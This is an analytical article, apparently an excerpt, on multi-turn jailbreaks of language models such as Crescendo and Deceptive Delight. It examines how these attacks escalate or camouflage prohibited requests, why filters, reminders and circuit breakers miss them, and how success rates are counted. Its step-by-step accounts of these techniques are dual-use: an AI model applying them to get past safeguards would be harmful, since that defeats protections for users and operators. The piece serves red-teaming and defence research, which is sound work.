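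Crescendo also depended less than some rivals on a lenient judge. When Zhang and colleagues counted only successes that three judge models all accepted, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74.2% to 64.8%, while that of a method called Foot-In-The-Door fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. With both the small budget and the three judges, Crescendo had the highest success rate of the five methods on every model except GPT-5, where it reached 18.3%.

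### What filters and reminders stopped

The 2024 paper contains less evidence about filters than about models. In the manual tests, the only such evidence is that the output filter intervened twice on Gemini. In the automated tests, the tool treated a filter's intervention like a refusal by the model and tried another wording. The success rates therefore don't show how many messages or replies a filter blocked during the attacks.

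The scores from the two commercial moderation services are more informative. Microsoft's service rated severity from 0 to 7, and Google's gave scores from 0 to 1. For the article calling climate change a hoax, the judge gave GPT-4's best attempt 100 out of 100, but Microsoft's service rated none of the attempts above 0. The judge gave the best article against vaccines 85, and Microsoft's highest severity rating for that task was 1. Such low scores are to be expected from services that don't cover misinformation.

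The scores for the drug recipe were less predictable. Microsoft's service gave it a severity of up to 5, in the self-harm category, while Google's highest score was 0.07, for toxicity. Google's service mostly measured rudeness, threats and sexual content, which a drug recipe need not contain. An output filter can therefore process a complete harmful reply and still let it through because it checks for other kinds of content.

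Russinovich and colleagues also tested two defences that work through the model itself, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization. Both attach a reminder about ethical behaviour to each user message. They report that the reminders lowered the success rate on some tasks, but Crescendomation still succeeded on many, especially when it could use more turns or rephrase more often.

A well-placed reminder could plausibly help somewhat. In the swear-word experiment, a remark about the word being controversial interrupted the rise in compliance. But a reminder to refuse harmful requests only works if the model recognises the current request as harmful, which the small steps make less likely.

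Circuit breakers, a more elaborate defence, had a similar weakness. This training changes how a model internally represents harmful text, so that its answer breaks off or turns into nonsense. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran up to 20 automated Crescendo attempts on each of ten tasks, and circuit breakers lowered the overall success rate only from 64.2% to 54.2%. In earlier tests by the inventors of circuit breakers, a range of single-turn attacks had succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. The training had used single exchanges, and its protection mostly failed to carry over to multi-turn conversations.

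The effect also varied by task. The success rate for instructions on making a petrol bomb fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while the rate for illegal firearm conversion rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. Each task had few attempts, so the increase may well be chance, but the much larger fall is less likely to be.

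## Camouflage: placing a harmful topic among harmless ones

Unlike a Crescendo conversation, a camouflage attack includes the prohibited request from the start and surrounds it with harmless material to make the whole look innocent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one such method in *Deceptive Delight*, published in October 2024. The attacker first asks a model for a text that connects a prohibited topic with a few cheerful ones, then asks for more detail about all the topics. In an optional third message, the attacker asks for more about the prohibited one.

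Someone who wants to know how the detective novel ends could ask the publisher's chatbot for a cheerful postcard from the hotel that mentions the breakfast, the view and the arrest. A chatbot that would refuse to name the thief if asked directly might still write that the eggs were excellent, the sea was calm and the police arrested the pianist.

### 8,000 attempts without filters

Unit 42 wrote 40 prohibited topics in six categories: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and a general category called "dangerous". The team made five versions of the attack for each topic, varying the harmless topics or their number. It ran each version five times on each of eight models, which it didn't name:

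40 × 5 × 5 × 8 = 8,000

A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 5 on harmfulness and on quality, meaning how relevant and detailed the reply was on the prohibited topic. An attempt succeeded if both scores were at least 3, so a reply with one alarming sentence and no useful information didn't count.

Unit 42's attempts succeeded 5.8% of the time when it sent the topics to the models directly and 64.6% of the time when it used Deceptive Delight. Models that complied more often with the direct requests also tended to comply more often with the disguised ones. The 64.6% is an average over single attempts, like Crescendo's 56.2% on GPT-4, but the two tests were too different to show which method is stronger.

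The average harmfulness of the replies rose by 21% from the second turn to the third, and their quality rose by 33%. A fourth turn brought no further gain, and some models' scores fell slightly. Unit 42 suspects that the conversation by then contains so much harmful text that the model's safety training reacts to it, but didn't test this explanation. In the Crescendo experiments, by contrast, more text on the subject generally made the model more willing to comply.

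Violent topics had the highest success rate on most models, while sexual and hateful topics had much lower rates. Unit 42 cautions that these differences may reflect the topics it wrote and how the judge rates severity. With forty topics in six categories, each category averages fewer than seven, so one or two easy topics could noticeably shift a category's result.

A more serious limitation is that Unit 42 switched off all content filters to study the models' own refusals. The 64.6% therefore measures how well refusal training holds up, not how often the attack would get past the filters in a finished product. Unit 42 also argues that the harmless material would mislead filters, which have to be fast and are therefore less capable than the models they protect. That may well be true, but these tests provide no evidence for it.

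### How much the missing filters could matter

Unit 42 did use filters when it tested another multi-turn method, *Bad Likert Judge*, on six models. In this method, the attacker asks the model to grade texts for harmfulness and then to write an example for each grade. With every available filter on its strongest setting, the success rate reportedly fell by an average of 89.2 percentage points. That is impossible, because the highest success rate without filters was 87.6%. The figure is probably a relative fall, which would mean the filters stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that worked without them.

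The effect on Deceptive Delight could be smaller. A request to grade harmful texts has to describe the harm fairly openly, which gives an input filter more to detect. Many products also use milder settings, which Google Cloud advises its customers to start with.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three cloud platforms on their strictest settings. The team tested 123 single-prompt jailbreaks on the same language model on every platform. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the prompts and gave harmful replies to the other 14. The three platforms' output filters caught 9, 13 and 8 of those replies.

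The input filters, tested separately, missed 71 prompts in total, 59 of which used role-play. This fits the idea that a disguise can mislead a filter, but it isn't conclusive, because if most of the 123 prompts used role-play, most of the misses would too, even if role-play had no effect. The counts for one platform also leave seven prompts unaccounted for.

In January 2025, Unit 42 tried Deceptive Delight, Crescendo and Bad Likert Judge on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* mentions "significant bypass rates" but gives only worked examples, without figures. With Deceptive Delight, the model wrote code for attacks on computer systems, including a rudimentary script for running commands remotely. The examples all come from a single distilled model (one trained on the output of a larger model), and they show that the method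 can work but not how often.

### Whether the model overlooks the harmful part

Unit 42 attributes the attack's success to language models' limited "attention span". When a text mixes harmless and harmful material, the model focuses on the harmless part and overlooks the rest, much as a person skimming a long report may miss a warning.

Unit 42 describes this span as the amount of text a model can keep track of. Taken literally, that is an unlikely cause, because a request involving three topics fits in a few sentences, and leading models in 2024 could take in many thousands of words.

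The technical meaning of attention offers a more plausible version. As a model processes a text, it gives each token i a raw score sᵢ for its relevance to the current step, and turns these scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Attention weights add up to 1, so adding text can reduce the share that goes to the harmful part. If all tokens had equal scores, a harmful phrase of 10 tokens would get half the attention in a text of 20 tokens and a tenth in a text of 100. But scores differ between tokens, so a model could still give the harmful phrase most of the weight.

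Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured these weights in four open models during three other kinds of jailbreak. In one, a program adds 60 tokens after a harmful request and keeps changing them until the model complies. In Google's Gemma 2, typical attention to the request fell from about 0.8 times its level for the request alone at the start of the attack to about 0.3 times at the end. The number of added tokens stayed the same, so this fall came from changes in their content.

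Hu and colleagues then changed the calculation to concentrate attention on fewer tokens, and the attacks succeeded less often. They point out that the model may be detecting the harmful request again, or it may be focusing so much on the surrounding text that it no longer answers the request. Only the first possibility would support Unit 42's explanation, and they didn't test Deceptive Delight.

Unit 42's results are ambiguous too. The success rate was 63.7% with one harmless topic, 68.6% with two and 60.5% with three. If harmless material worked only by distracting the model, three topics should have worked at least as well as two. Unit 42 attributes the drop to lower quality, because a text about more topics contains less detail about the prohibited one. The model may have overlooked the harm more often but still failed to write anything useful. However, Unit 42 doesn't consider the differences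 significant.

The model may also recognise the harm and comply anyway. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 models before and after safety and instruction training, and attributes harm recognition and refusal largely to different components of the network. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes an attack under which models complied even though their internal signal of harm was as strong as for requests they refused. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to recognise the harm.

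### What a controlled test would need

Deceptive Delight adds harmless topics, a cheerful tone, a request for a connected text and further turns all at once. To test the attention explanation, researchers would need to vary only the amount of harmless material while keeping the prohibited topic, tone, format and number of turns constant. A control version would repeat the prohibited topic as the text grew, so that its share of the text stayed the same. If dilution is the cause, compliance should rise in the first version and stay roughly level in the control. Researchers would also need to measure refusals separately from the quality of the replies.

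In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 filter models on short harmful passages placed in harmless text from Wikipedia. As they increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful texts that the filters caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage instead, the share fell only from 85% to 67.5%, so dilution reduced detection more than length alone did.

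Most of these texts were far longer than a Deceptive Delight conversation. But when the harmless text came from real chats, the detection rate of six filters fell from 68.7% at 256 words to 59.3% at 512. This makes Unit 42's claim about filters more credible, although the experiment did not test Deceptive Delight itself.

Even a small amount of harmless text can change a filter's verdict. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless reference documents to harmful queries, as a chatbot does when it looks something up. The verdict changed in about 11% of cases for input filters and 8% for output filters, and most of the input-filter changes were from right to wrong. Adding one document caused most of the effect, and increasing the number to ten usually made little difference.

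The closest causal test of dilution in the models themselves involves systems that process images and use software tools, where the user's original request can get lost among the tools' results. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), showing the model the request again lowered its rate of failing to refuse by 7.6% on average. Dilution seems to have contributed to those failures, but an effect of that size leaves most of them unexplained.

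### Camouflage in a single prompt

Some camouflage attacks need only one message. In 2024, Unit 42 tried several kinds of single-prompt jailbreak on 17 public AI products and found storytelling the most effective (*Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*). Prompts that hid the request in a story succeeded between 52.1% and 73.9% of the time, depending on the type of prohibited content. Unlike the Deceptive Delight figure, these rates were measured with any filters the products had in place.

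Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025), in *Behind the Mask*, studied a different single-prompt disguise. Their benchmark contains 400 prompts that they consider harmful and 100 harmless ones. Each harmful prompt presents a task as an ordinary engineering or scientific problem, rather than mixing topics as Deceptive Delight does. The danger lies in what the finished design could do. Reading the conversation history doesn't help a filter detect these prompts, because there are no earlier messages.

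Zheng and colleagues sent the prompts to three small open models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The models fully complied with 94.25% of the harmful prompts and fully refused the rest. GPT-4o also scored the replies for potential harm, on a scale where 20 is safest. Replies to the harmful prompts averaged about 9, and replies to the harmless ones nearly 20.

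The compliance figures are identical for all three models. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shared weakness, but three different models would be unlikely to refuse exactly the same number of prompts, so an error in judging or counting may also explain the match.

The results also lack a baseline for how often the same models would have complied with the same requests in plain words, so we can't tell from the 94.25% figure how much the disguise helped. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their harmful prompts are more technical than the harmless ones, so some differences in the scores may reflect difficulty rather than harm.

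It isn't always clear that a model should have refused, either. One of the prompts asks for a fast drone made of light, easily available materials, which a hobbyist might also want. The judge also had some trouble with harmless prompts. It gave 5 out of 20 for safety precautions to a story about a friendly robot helping a gardener.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) has a better-controlled design. Its 805 prompts form 115 sets. Within each set, the task and its complexity stay the same while the user's apparent intent changes. If a model treats the prompts in a set differently, the apparent intent is a much more likely reason than technical difficulty.

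### What each attack demands of a filter

Camouflage hides a harmful purpose by surrounding it with harmless material in the same text, whereas Crescendo spreads it over several turns, so a filter has to handle the two differently.

| | Crescendo | Deceptive Delight |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Asks a general question | Names the prohibited topic among harmless ones |
| Later messages | Build on the latest reply in small steps | Ask for more detail about topics already present |
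| Main task for an input filter | Connect the message with earlier turns | Notice a small part of the first message, then connect later ones with it |
| Main task for an output filter | Recognise the harmful reply when it comes | Find a harmful passage in a mostly harmless reply |

The postcard request mentions the arrest, so a per-message filter has evidence that it lacked in the five-question conversation. At this point, the filter needs a closer reading of the message rather than more conversation history. But the second message asks for more detail about everything, which means little without the first.

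A filter can examine a text more closely by splitting it into short pieces, checking each one and blocking the text if any piece fails. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on an existing attack that buries a harmful instruction in a long harmless text. The average detection rate of six filters rose from 65% to 81%.

Splitting gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share p of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless text of N pieces is

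1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1% and 20 pieces, this is about 18%.

Splitting also does nothing against Crescendo, so a filter meant to stop both attacks has to read the whole conversation as well as examine small passages. Filters that check a reply while the model is still writing it face the added problem of not having the rest of the text. *FreoStream* (2026) links this problem to both blocking sensitive but harmless content and missing jailbreaks. In a camouflage attack, such a filter may have to judge an alarming sentence before it is clear what kind of story the sentence belongs to.

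Deceptive Delight may be easier to recognise than Crescendo in one respect, because its messages follow much the same plan each time, while Crescendo's vary. A filter could perhaps learn the pattern, but it would also have to allow harmless requests for stories about three unrelated things, such as those from parents of small children.

The two methods also overlap. Deceptive Delight disguises the topic in the first turn and then asks for more and more detail, so a success in the third turn may result as much from the escalation as from the camouflage.

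## Whether order, length or repeated attempts explain the success

A multi-turn jailbreak differs from a direct request in at least three ways. The attacker asks questions in a deliberate order, gives the model more text to read, and gets several replies, any of which may count as a success. Each difference could explain why the method works.

Suppose a publisher's chatbot has been instructed to keep a book's ending secret, but a reader gets it to name the jewel thief with a tenth message. The order of the messages may explain this, if the first nine questions made the tenth look like another ordinary question about the plot. Length may explain it instead, if the instruction has less effect in a long conversation. In that case any nine questions would have worked, even ones unrelated to the book. Or repeated attempts may explain it, if the chatbot reveals the ending one time in ten regardless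 of what came before and the reader asked ten times.

The three explanations predict different results when researchers change one feature of an attack:

| Change | If order explains the success | If length does | If repeated attempts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the earlier turns | Success falls | Little change | Little change |
| Replace the earlier turns with unrelated text of the same length | Success falls | Little change | Success falls, because fewer turns are attempts |
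| Make the same number of attempts in new conversations | Success falls | Success falls | Little change |

More than one explanation can apply to the same attack. A good order might make each attempt more likely to work, and an attacker could then make many attempts.

### Escalating compared with asking again

Li and colleagues compared escalation with persistence on 100 prohibited requests and four models. In the first condition, they sent each request once, directly. In the second, a program made the same request up to ten times in one conversation, rewording it after each refusal. In the third, the program used Foot-In-The-Door, a method resembling Crescendo, which started with safe, related subjects and worked up to the request within ten turns. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and one reply scoring at least 4 counted as a success.

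| Model | Direct request | Persistent rephrasing | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Asking again added between two and six percentage points. With 100 requests, any one of these gains could be due to chance, though all four go in the same direction. Escalation did better than persistence by 35 to 59 points, which is far too much to be due to chance. The last two columns would be similar if only the number of turns mattered.

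The comparison is a weaker test of length, because both conditions had the same limit on turns but not necessarily the same amount of text. A refusal may take one sentence, while an answer to a harmless question can run to several paragraphs, so the escalating conversations probably contained many more words.

The judge could also have favoured escalation. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, Foot-In-The-Door lost most of its measured success. Li and colleagues made their comparison fairer by using the same judge in every condition. But an escalating conversation produces many answers that come close to the prohibited request, and these give a lenient judge more chances to record a success than refusals do.

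### The same number of turns in a different order

In a second test, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and used another attack method on seven models. Each conversation led up to one of 50 prohibited questions. The earlier questions came from a collection graded by how malicious each question is. The researchers arranged them by rising severity, repeated mild ones, or mixed the levels at random.

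| Model | Rising severity | Repeated mild turns | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues write that rising severity had the strongest results on all the models. However, its success rate tied with that of repeated mild turns on both Vicuna models and with that of random order on Mistral. It beat repeated mild turns by a large margin on Llama-3 and Gemma, but by only two to five questions out of 50 on Mistral, ChatGLM and Qwen2.

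Order must matter on the Vicuna models because random order did so badly there, even though questions of rising severity did no better than mild ones. Random order may have done badly because a severe question near the beginning drew a refusal, which then stayed in the conversation history. Order hardly mattered on Mistral and Qwen2.

Li and colleagues also list how much each arrangement raised the success rate, apparently from its level at the start. Repeating mild turns raised it by 46 points on Llama-3, 90 on the smaller Vicuna and 96 on Qwen2, so much of the effect on these models doesn't require escalation. This doesn't show that length was responsible, because the repeated questions were mildly malicious. Nine harmless questions on an unrelated topic would test length better.

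Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested order more directly in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They took conversations made with their own multi-turn method and changed only what came before the final question. Shuffling the earlier parts substantially reduced compliance even though the model still received the same content, a drop that length or the number of attempts would not explain.

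Cutting the history also reduced compliance, which on its own could be due to either order or length. But the model complied less when it received the last two parts of the conversation than when it received only the last one, so adding text weakened the attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation distracts the model once the opening that gave it a purpose is gone.

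### Whether a long conversation is enough

The longest conversations in this literature are in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026). Salmani and Lewis had one copy of a language model play a user who keeps pursuing one prohibited request, while another copy answered. They tested three open models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, on two requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons. Llama Guard labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

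The models' first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the request. The share of safe replies fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and to 15% to 44% by the fifty-first.

Length is only one possible cause. Salmani and Lewis note that their experiment can't separate the effects of the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, because all three accumulated together. They also checked whether the simulated user simply became more aggressive. Llama Guard generally rated the user's messages as safer as the conversation went on, while it rated the model's replies as less safe. But Crescendo shows that a message rated as safe can still lead towards a prohibited answer.

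Repeated attempts could produce the same decline. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, and a model that has given one unsafe reply may give more. Suppose that at each turn a fixed share of the conversations that are still safe becomes unsafe, and none becomes safe again. The share of safe replies would then fall with every turn, even though a conversation that was still safe would be no more likely to become unsafe at turn forty than at turn four.

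It is also unclear why persistence was much more effective here than in the test by Li and colleagues, where up to ten attempts added at most six points. The simulated user may have found better approaches than rewording. The tests also judged success by different standards, and a reply can be unsafe without fulfilling the request. Two requests are too few to show how common such a decline is.

A much shorter experiment suggests that adding text does not always weaken a refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models to name an institution of a given kind that deserved a given criticism, such as the worst offender in some category. All nine were less likely to name one after first answering a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution, with compliance falling by between 3.7 and 34.5 points.

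In the Llama-2 probability experiment, a harmless opening had the opposite effect and made compliance much more likely. The two experiments used very different models and requests, and one harmless question is not a long conversation. Jordan's models were also giving opinions rather than dangerous instructions. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that more history reduces refusal.

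### Ten attempts in one conversation and ten fresh starts

A language model's output is usually partly random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time. Repeated attempts are therefore a serious alternative to order and length as an explanation. If ten direct requests in ten new chats were independent, and each succeeded at the rate Li and colleagues measured, they would together do about as well as escalation. At least one would succeed about 98% of the time on Llama-3, compared with 96% for escalation; almost always on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 82%; 72% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 71%; and 40% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 44%.

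The calculation probably overestimates how often repeated blunt requests would succeed, because it assumes that all 100 requests have the same chance. GPT-4o's 12% could instead mean that the model always answers 12 of the requests and never answers the other 88, in which case ten attempts at each would still succeed on only 12%. The real figure for ten fresh starts probably lies between 12% and 72%, so escalation could have a large advantage or almost none.

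The persistent rephrasing in Li and colleagues' test doesn't narrow this range much, because it took place within one conversation. From the second attempt on, the model received its earlier refusals along with the new request, which wouldn't happen if each attempt began in a new chat.

When Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted a refusal into a conversation and kept the final question the same, compliance fell wherever they put it. The effect was strongest when the refusal came late or replaced the opening. Repeatedly rephrasing a request in one conversation may therefore have succeeded less often than the same number of attempts in new conversations would have.

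The effect varies by model. Jordan had models refuse an extreme version of a request for an opinion and then asked for a milder one. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied with the milder request 65.8% of the time after refusing, compared with 29.3% when it came first. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less often after refusing, at 1.7% compared with 24.7%. But a previous refusal lowered Opus 5's compliance by 13.3 points on requests from public safety tests, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

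Li, Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing fresh starts. Their method succeeded on 94% of requests to Llama-3-8B. They report that this rate fell by 25.5% when they removed the conversation history, so that the model received each message as a separate query. They take this as confirmation that isolated prompts can't explain the failures. But the attack still succeeded on roughly 70% of the requests without any history, whether the 25.5% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. The separate messages were carefully worded, so the test doesn't show how often plain repetition would succeed, but repeated attempts could explain more of the success than the researchers suggest.

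Extra chances also matter more to some attack methods than to others. Under Zhang and colleagues' smaller attack budget, which ruled out fresh starts, Crescendo's success rate barely changed, but the success rates of three other multi-turn methods, ActorBreaker, X-Teaming and Chain of Attack, fell by between 12 and 36 points, depending on the method and the model. Much of their reported success had come from abandoning failing conversations and starting new ones. Crescendo was still allowed up to ten attempts to get a useful reply, so the test didn't eliminate repeated attempts entirely.

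Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's message-writing component with those of other methods, and the success rate fell substantially. Changing how Crescendo revised failed messages, or when it retried and restarted, generally made less difference. Crescendo writes each message in response to the conversation so far, so this result suggests that its success comes mainly from what the messages contain and how they connect.

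*MultiBreak* (2026) allows only one attempt per request, which removes the advantage of starting over. In its comparison, multi-turn conversations exposed more failures than single adversarial messages with the same aims. However, a separate attack tool wrote the single messages, so some of the difference may be due to the tool.

A fairer test would allow the same number of replies to an escalating conversation, a persistent one, and a series of new chats that each contain the same direct request. It would also report results for each request, to show whether a low average means every request sometimes works or a few always do.

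### What changes inside the model

If order matters because earlier turns change how the model processes the final request, that change should be measurable inside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a longer Crescendo history usually made Llama-3-8B's internal representation of the same reply look less harmful. They also found such a change in a version of the model with circuit breakers.

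In their single-message test, the model generally still complied when it received the whole conversation as one message. That is only one attempt, so the text alone was enough without repeated attempts.

This doesn't show whether the order of the text or its length was responsible. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to shuffle the turns or replace them with unrelated text of the same length. They also examined only successful attacks. Failed attacks might produce a similar internal change, in which case the change wouldn't explain why some attacks work.

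Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a different signal, which earlier research had linked to refusal. A model's internal state at a given point is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can identify a direction r in the space of such lists that is associated with refusing, and suppressing it stops a model from refusing. If r has length 1, the strength of the refusal signal is

h · r = h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + … + hₙrₙ

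At the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the signal was 2.35 for a direct prohibited request. During the researchers' multi-turn attack, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the fall had happened by the end of the first turn, so the change looks more sudden than gradual.

But the opening message was worded differently from the direct request, so a low signal at that point may only mean it didn't look like something to refuse. Harmless conversations about technical subjects or fiction also produce a low signal, as Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a detector couldn't rely on this measurement alone.

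An attack can also work without the signal disappearing. The signal stayed clearly positive in the strongest conversations from X-Teaming and from ActorAttack, another multi-turn method, yet these methods succeeded on 85.5% and 79% of requests to the same model in the researchers' main comparison. The sudden fall may be particular to the method Li, Zhang and colleagues designed, and they didn't show that Crescendo produces it.

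### What each explanation implies for defence

If order explains the success, a safeguard has to judge the final request together with the turns that led to it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of detectors based on internal signals, argues that detection must consider the dialogue history for this reason. Developers would also need to train models on whole conversations, since single-request examples don't contain the sequence that makes the attack work.

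Innocent earlier turns might mislead the filter as well as the model, so it would be safer to check each reply twice, with and without those turns. The check that includes them could catch a reply that reveals the thief only in combination with earlier answers. The check without them could catch instructions that would be alarming on their own but look like part of a history lesson after four turns about history.

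If length is the problem, an operator could limit how long conversations run, repeat the safety instructions later on, or drop old turns before they reach the model. These measures don't require anyone to recognise an attack. Dropping turns could also disrupt an escalating sequence, so it might help even if order is the real cause. But it would annoy someone who has spent an hour discussing a novel if the chatbot forgot the first half of the conversation. The operator would also have to keep the full history for the filter, which would otherwise lose the evidence it needs.

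If repeated attempts explain the success, even reading one conversation perfectly won't stop a user who opens another. The operator has to make each attempt less likely to succeed, and keep counting refusals when the user edits a message or starts a new chat. The operator could then check an account more closely, or pause it, after nine refusals of the same request.

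## Success rates against deployed models and how they are counted

Two companies that make AI security tools tested multi-turn jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and got very different results. D'Angelo, in *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, reported for Promptfoo that a method called Hydra succeeded 78.5% of the time. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, reported a rate of 23.5% for Cisco. Both figures could be right. Promptfoo's figure covers one method in an evaluation that took about half an hour, while Cisco's combines five kinds of attack. The tests may also have differed in their tasks, how many retries they allowed and what they counted as a success, any of which can change a rate by tens of percentage points.

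### Ten attempts at the same task

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of how the others went, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the 2024 tests on GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in an average of 56.2% of attempts, and many-shot jailbreaking in 37.0%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 99.97% for Crescendo and 99.0% for many-shot jailbreaking. Reporting only the ten-attempt figures would make the two methods look about equally effective.

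Russinovich and colleagues observed 98% and 86%. The formula predicts that many-shot jailbreaking would fail all ten times on an average of about 0.5 of the 50 tasks, but it failed all ten times on seven.

The formula is wrong here because it treats all tasks as equally difficult. Suppose many-shot jailbreaking never works on seven of the tasks and works 43% of the time on each of the other 43. The average is still 37%. After ten attempts per task, the attack has worked at least once on nearly all of the 43 easier tasks and on none of the seven hard ones, so the at-least-once rate is 86%. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, but whenever their difficulty varies, the at-least-once rate is lower than the formula predicts from the average.

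An attacker is almost certain to succeed at any task except the seven hard ones, where more attempts don't help.

Repeated attempts also reduce the value of a partial defence. If a developer halved the chance that one attempt succeeds on the easier tasks, from 43% to 21.5%, the average success rate would also halve, but ten attempts would still succeed at least once on about 91% of those tasks.

### Retries inside a single attempt

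A single attempt can include retries that the success rate doesn't show. The Crescendo researchers edited refused messages, which removed the refusals from the conversation.

Suppose an attacker plans five messages, and the chatbot refuses each one 40% of the time. If the first refusal ends the attempt, all five messages have to get through, which happens 0.6⁵ or about 8% of the time. If the attacker may reword each refused message twice, and each new wording has the same chance as the first, the attempt succeeds

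(1 − 0.4³)⁵ ≈ 72%

of the time. Both results describe the same chatbot and the same five-message plan, and a researcher could report either as the success rate of one attempt. The finished transcript would be no help in telling them apart, because in both cases it would contain five messages and five helpful replies.

### Tasks, judges and useful answers

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of model. Across the 15 models that Conley and Chang tested, multi-turn attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on tasks about murder but only 3.7% of the time on tasks about bomb threats. These rates come from only 75 and 54 attacks, respectively, but the gap is too large to be chance. Attacks on less alarming subjects also counted toward the results, such as branded content, where 48% succeeded. A different mix of tasks would change the overall rate even if the models stayed the same.

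Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly for variety and partly because similar prompts had often worked. This is reasonable in a test meant to find weaknesses, but it means the rates don't estimate how often jailbreaks succeed in ordinary use.

Judges make mistakes in both directions. If the true success rate is s, and the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the failures and wrongly rejects a share b of the successes, the measured rate is

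s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

If 5% of attempts truly succeed, a judge that counts 10% of failures as successes and misses no real successes will give a measured rate of 14.5%. The error grows when researchers count a task as broken after any one success. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly counts 10% of its replies as successes, about 65% of tasks will have at least one apparent success after ten attempts, provided the judge's errors are independent.

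People can also disagree about whether a real reply was useful enough to count. In June 2026, according to SecurityWeek, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as evidence of a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, including answers about chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help, so each side could be right by its own definition.

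Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which could make such disagreements easier to settle. In September, the company reported no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. A scale gives more information than a yes or no, but a company has an interest in rating jailbreaks of its own product as less severe.

### The same model behind different safeguards

A success rate also depends on the safeguards between the attacker and the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. The same biological question could therefore succeed on Mythos and fail on Fable.

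A chatbot's operator can give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation starts. In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, than with no system prompt.

If the attacker sends the same messages, adding a filter that blocks replies can lower the number of successes but can't raise it. A rate measured without filters is therefore an upper limit for that attack on the filtered product, as long as everything else is the same. Attackers with better methods than the researchers used may exceed that rate.

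### A human red team in 2024

Many early defences did well in tests because the attacks were automated and used a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had professionals attack four such defences through an ordinary chat window. Most of the attackers had tested at least three leading language models before release.

The attackers worked on 240 HarmBench tasks per defence. One person had up to 30 minutes for each task, and a second person started over if the result was only a partial answer. A reviewer then checked each apparent success, and a third person could try if the reviewer rejected it. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4o also classified the reply as harmful. These checks make false successes less likely than in a test with a single judge model.

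All four defences were modified versions of Llama-3-8B with no added filters. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of them. The fourth, Cygnet, was a commercial model, so they took its results for automated attacks from its developers.

| Defence | Human attackers | Best single automated attack | At least one of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
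| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Li, Han and colleagues report in their abstract success rates above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates. That description fits latent adversarial training and Cygnet, but less well circuit breakers, which held up somewhat better against human attackers, and DeRTa, which had already failed against automated attacks.

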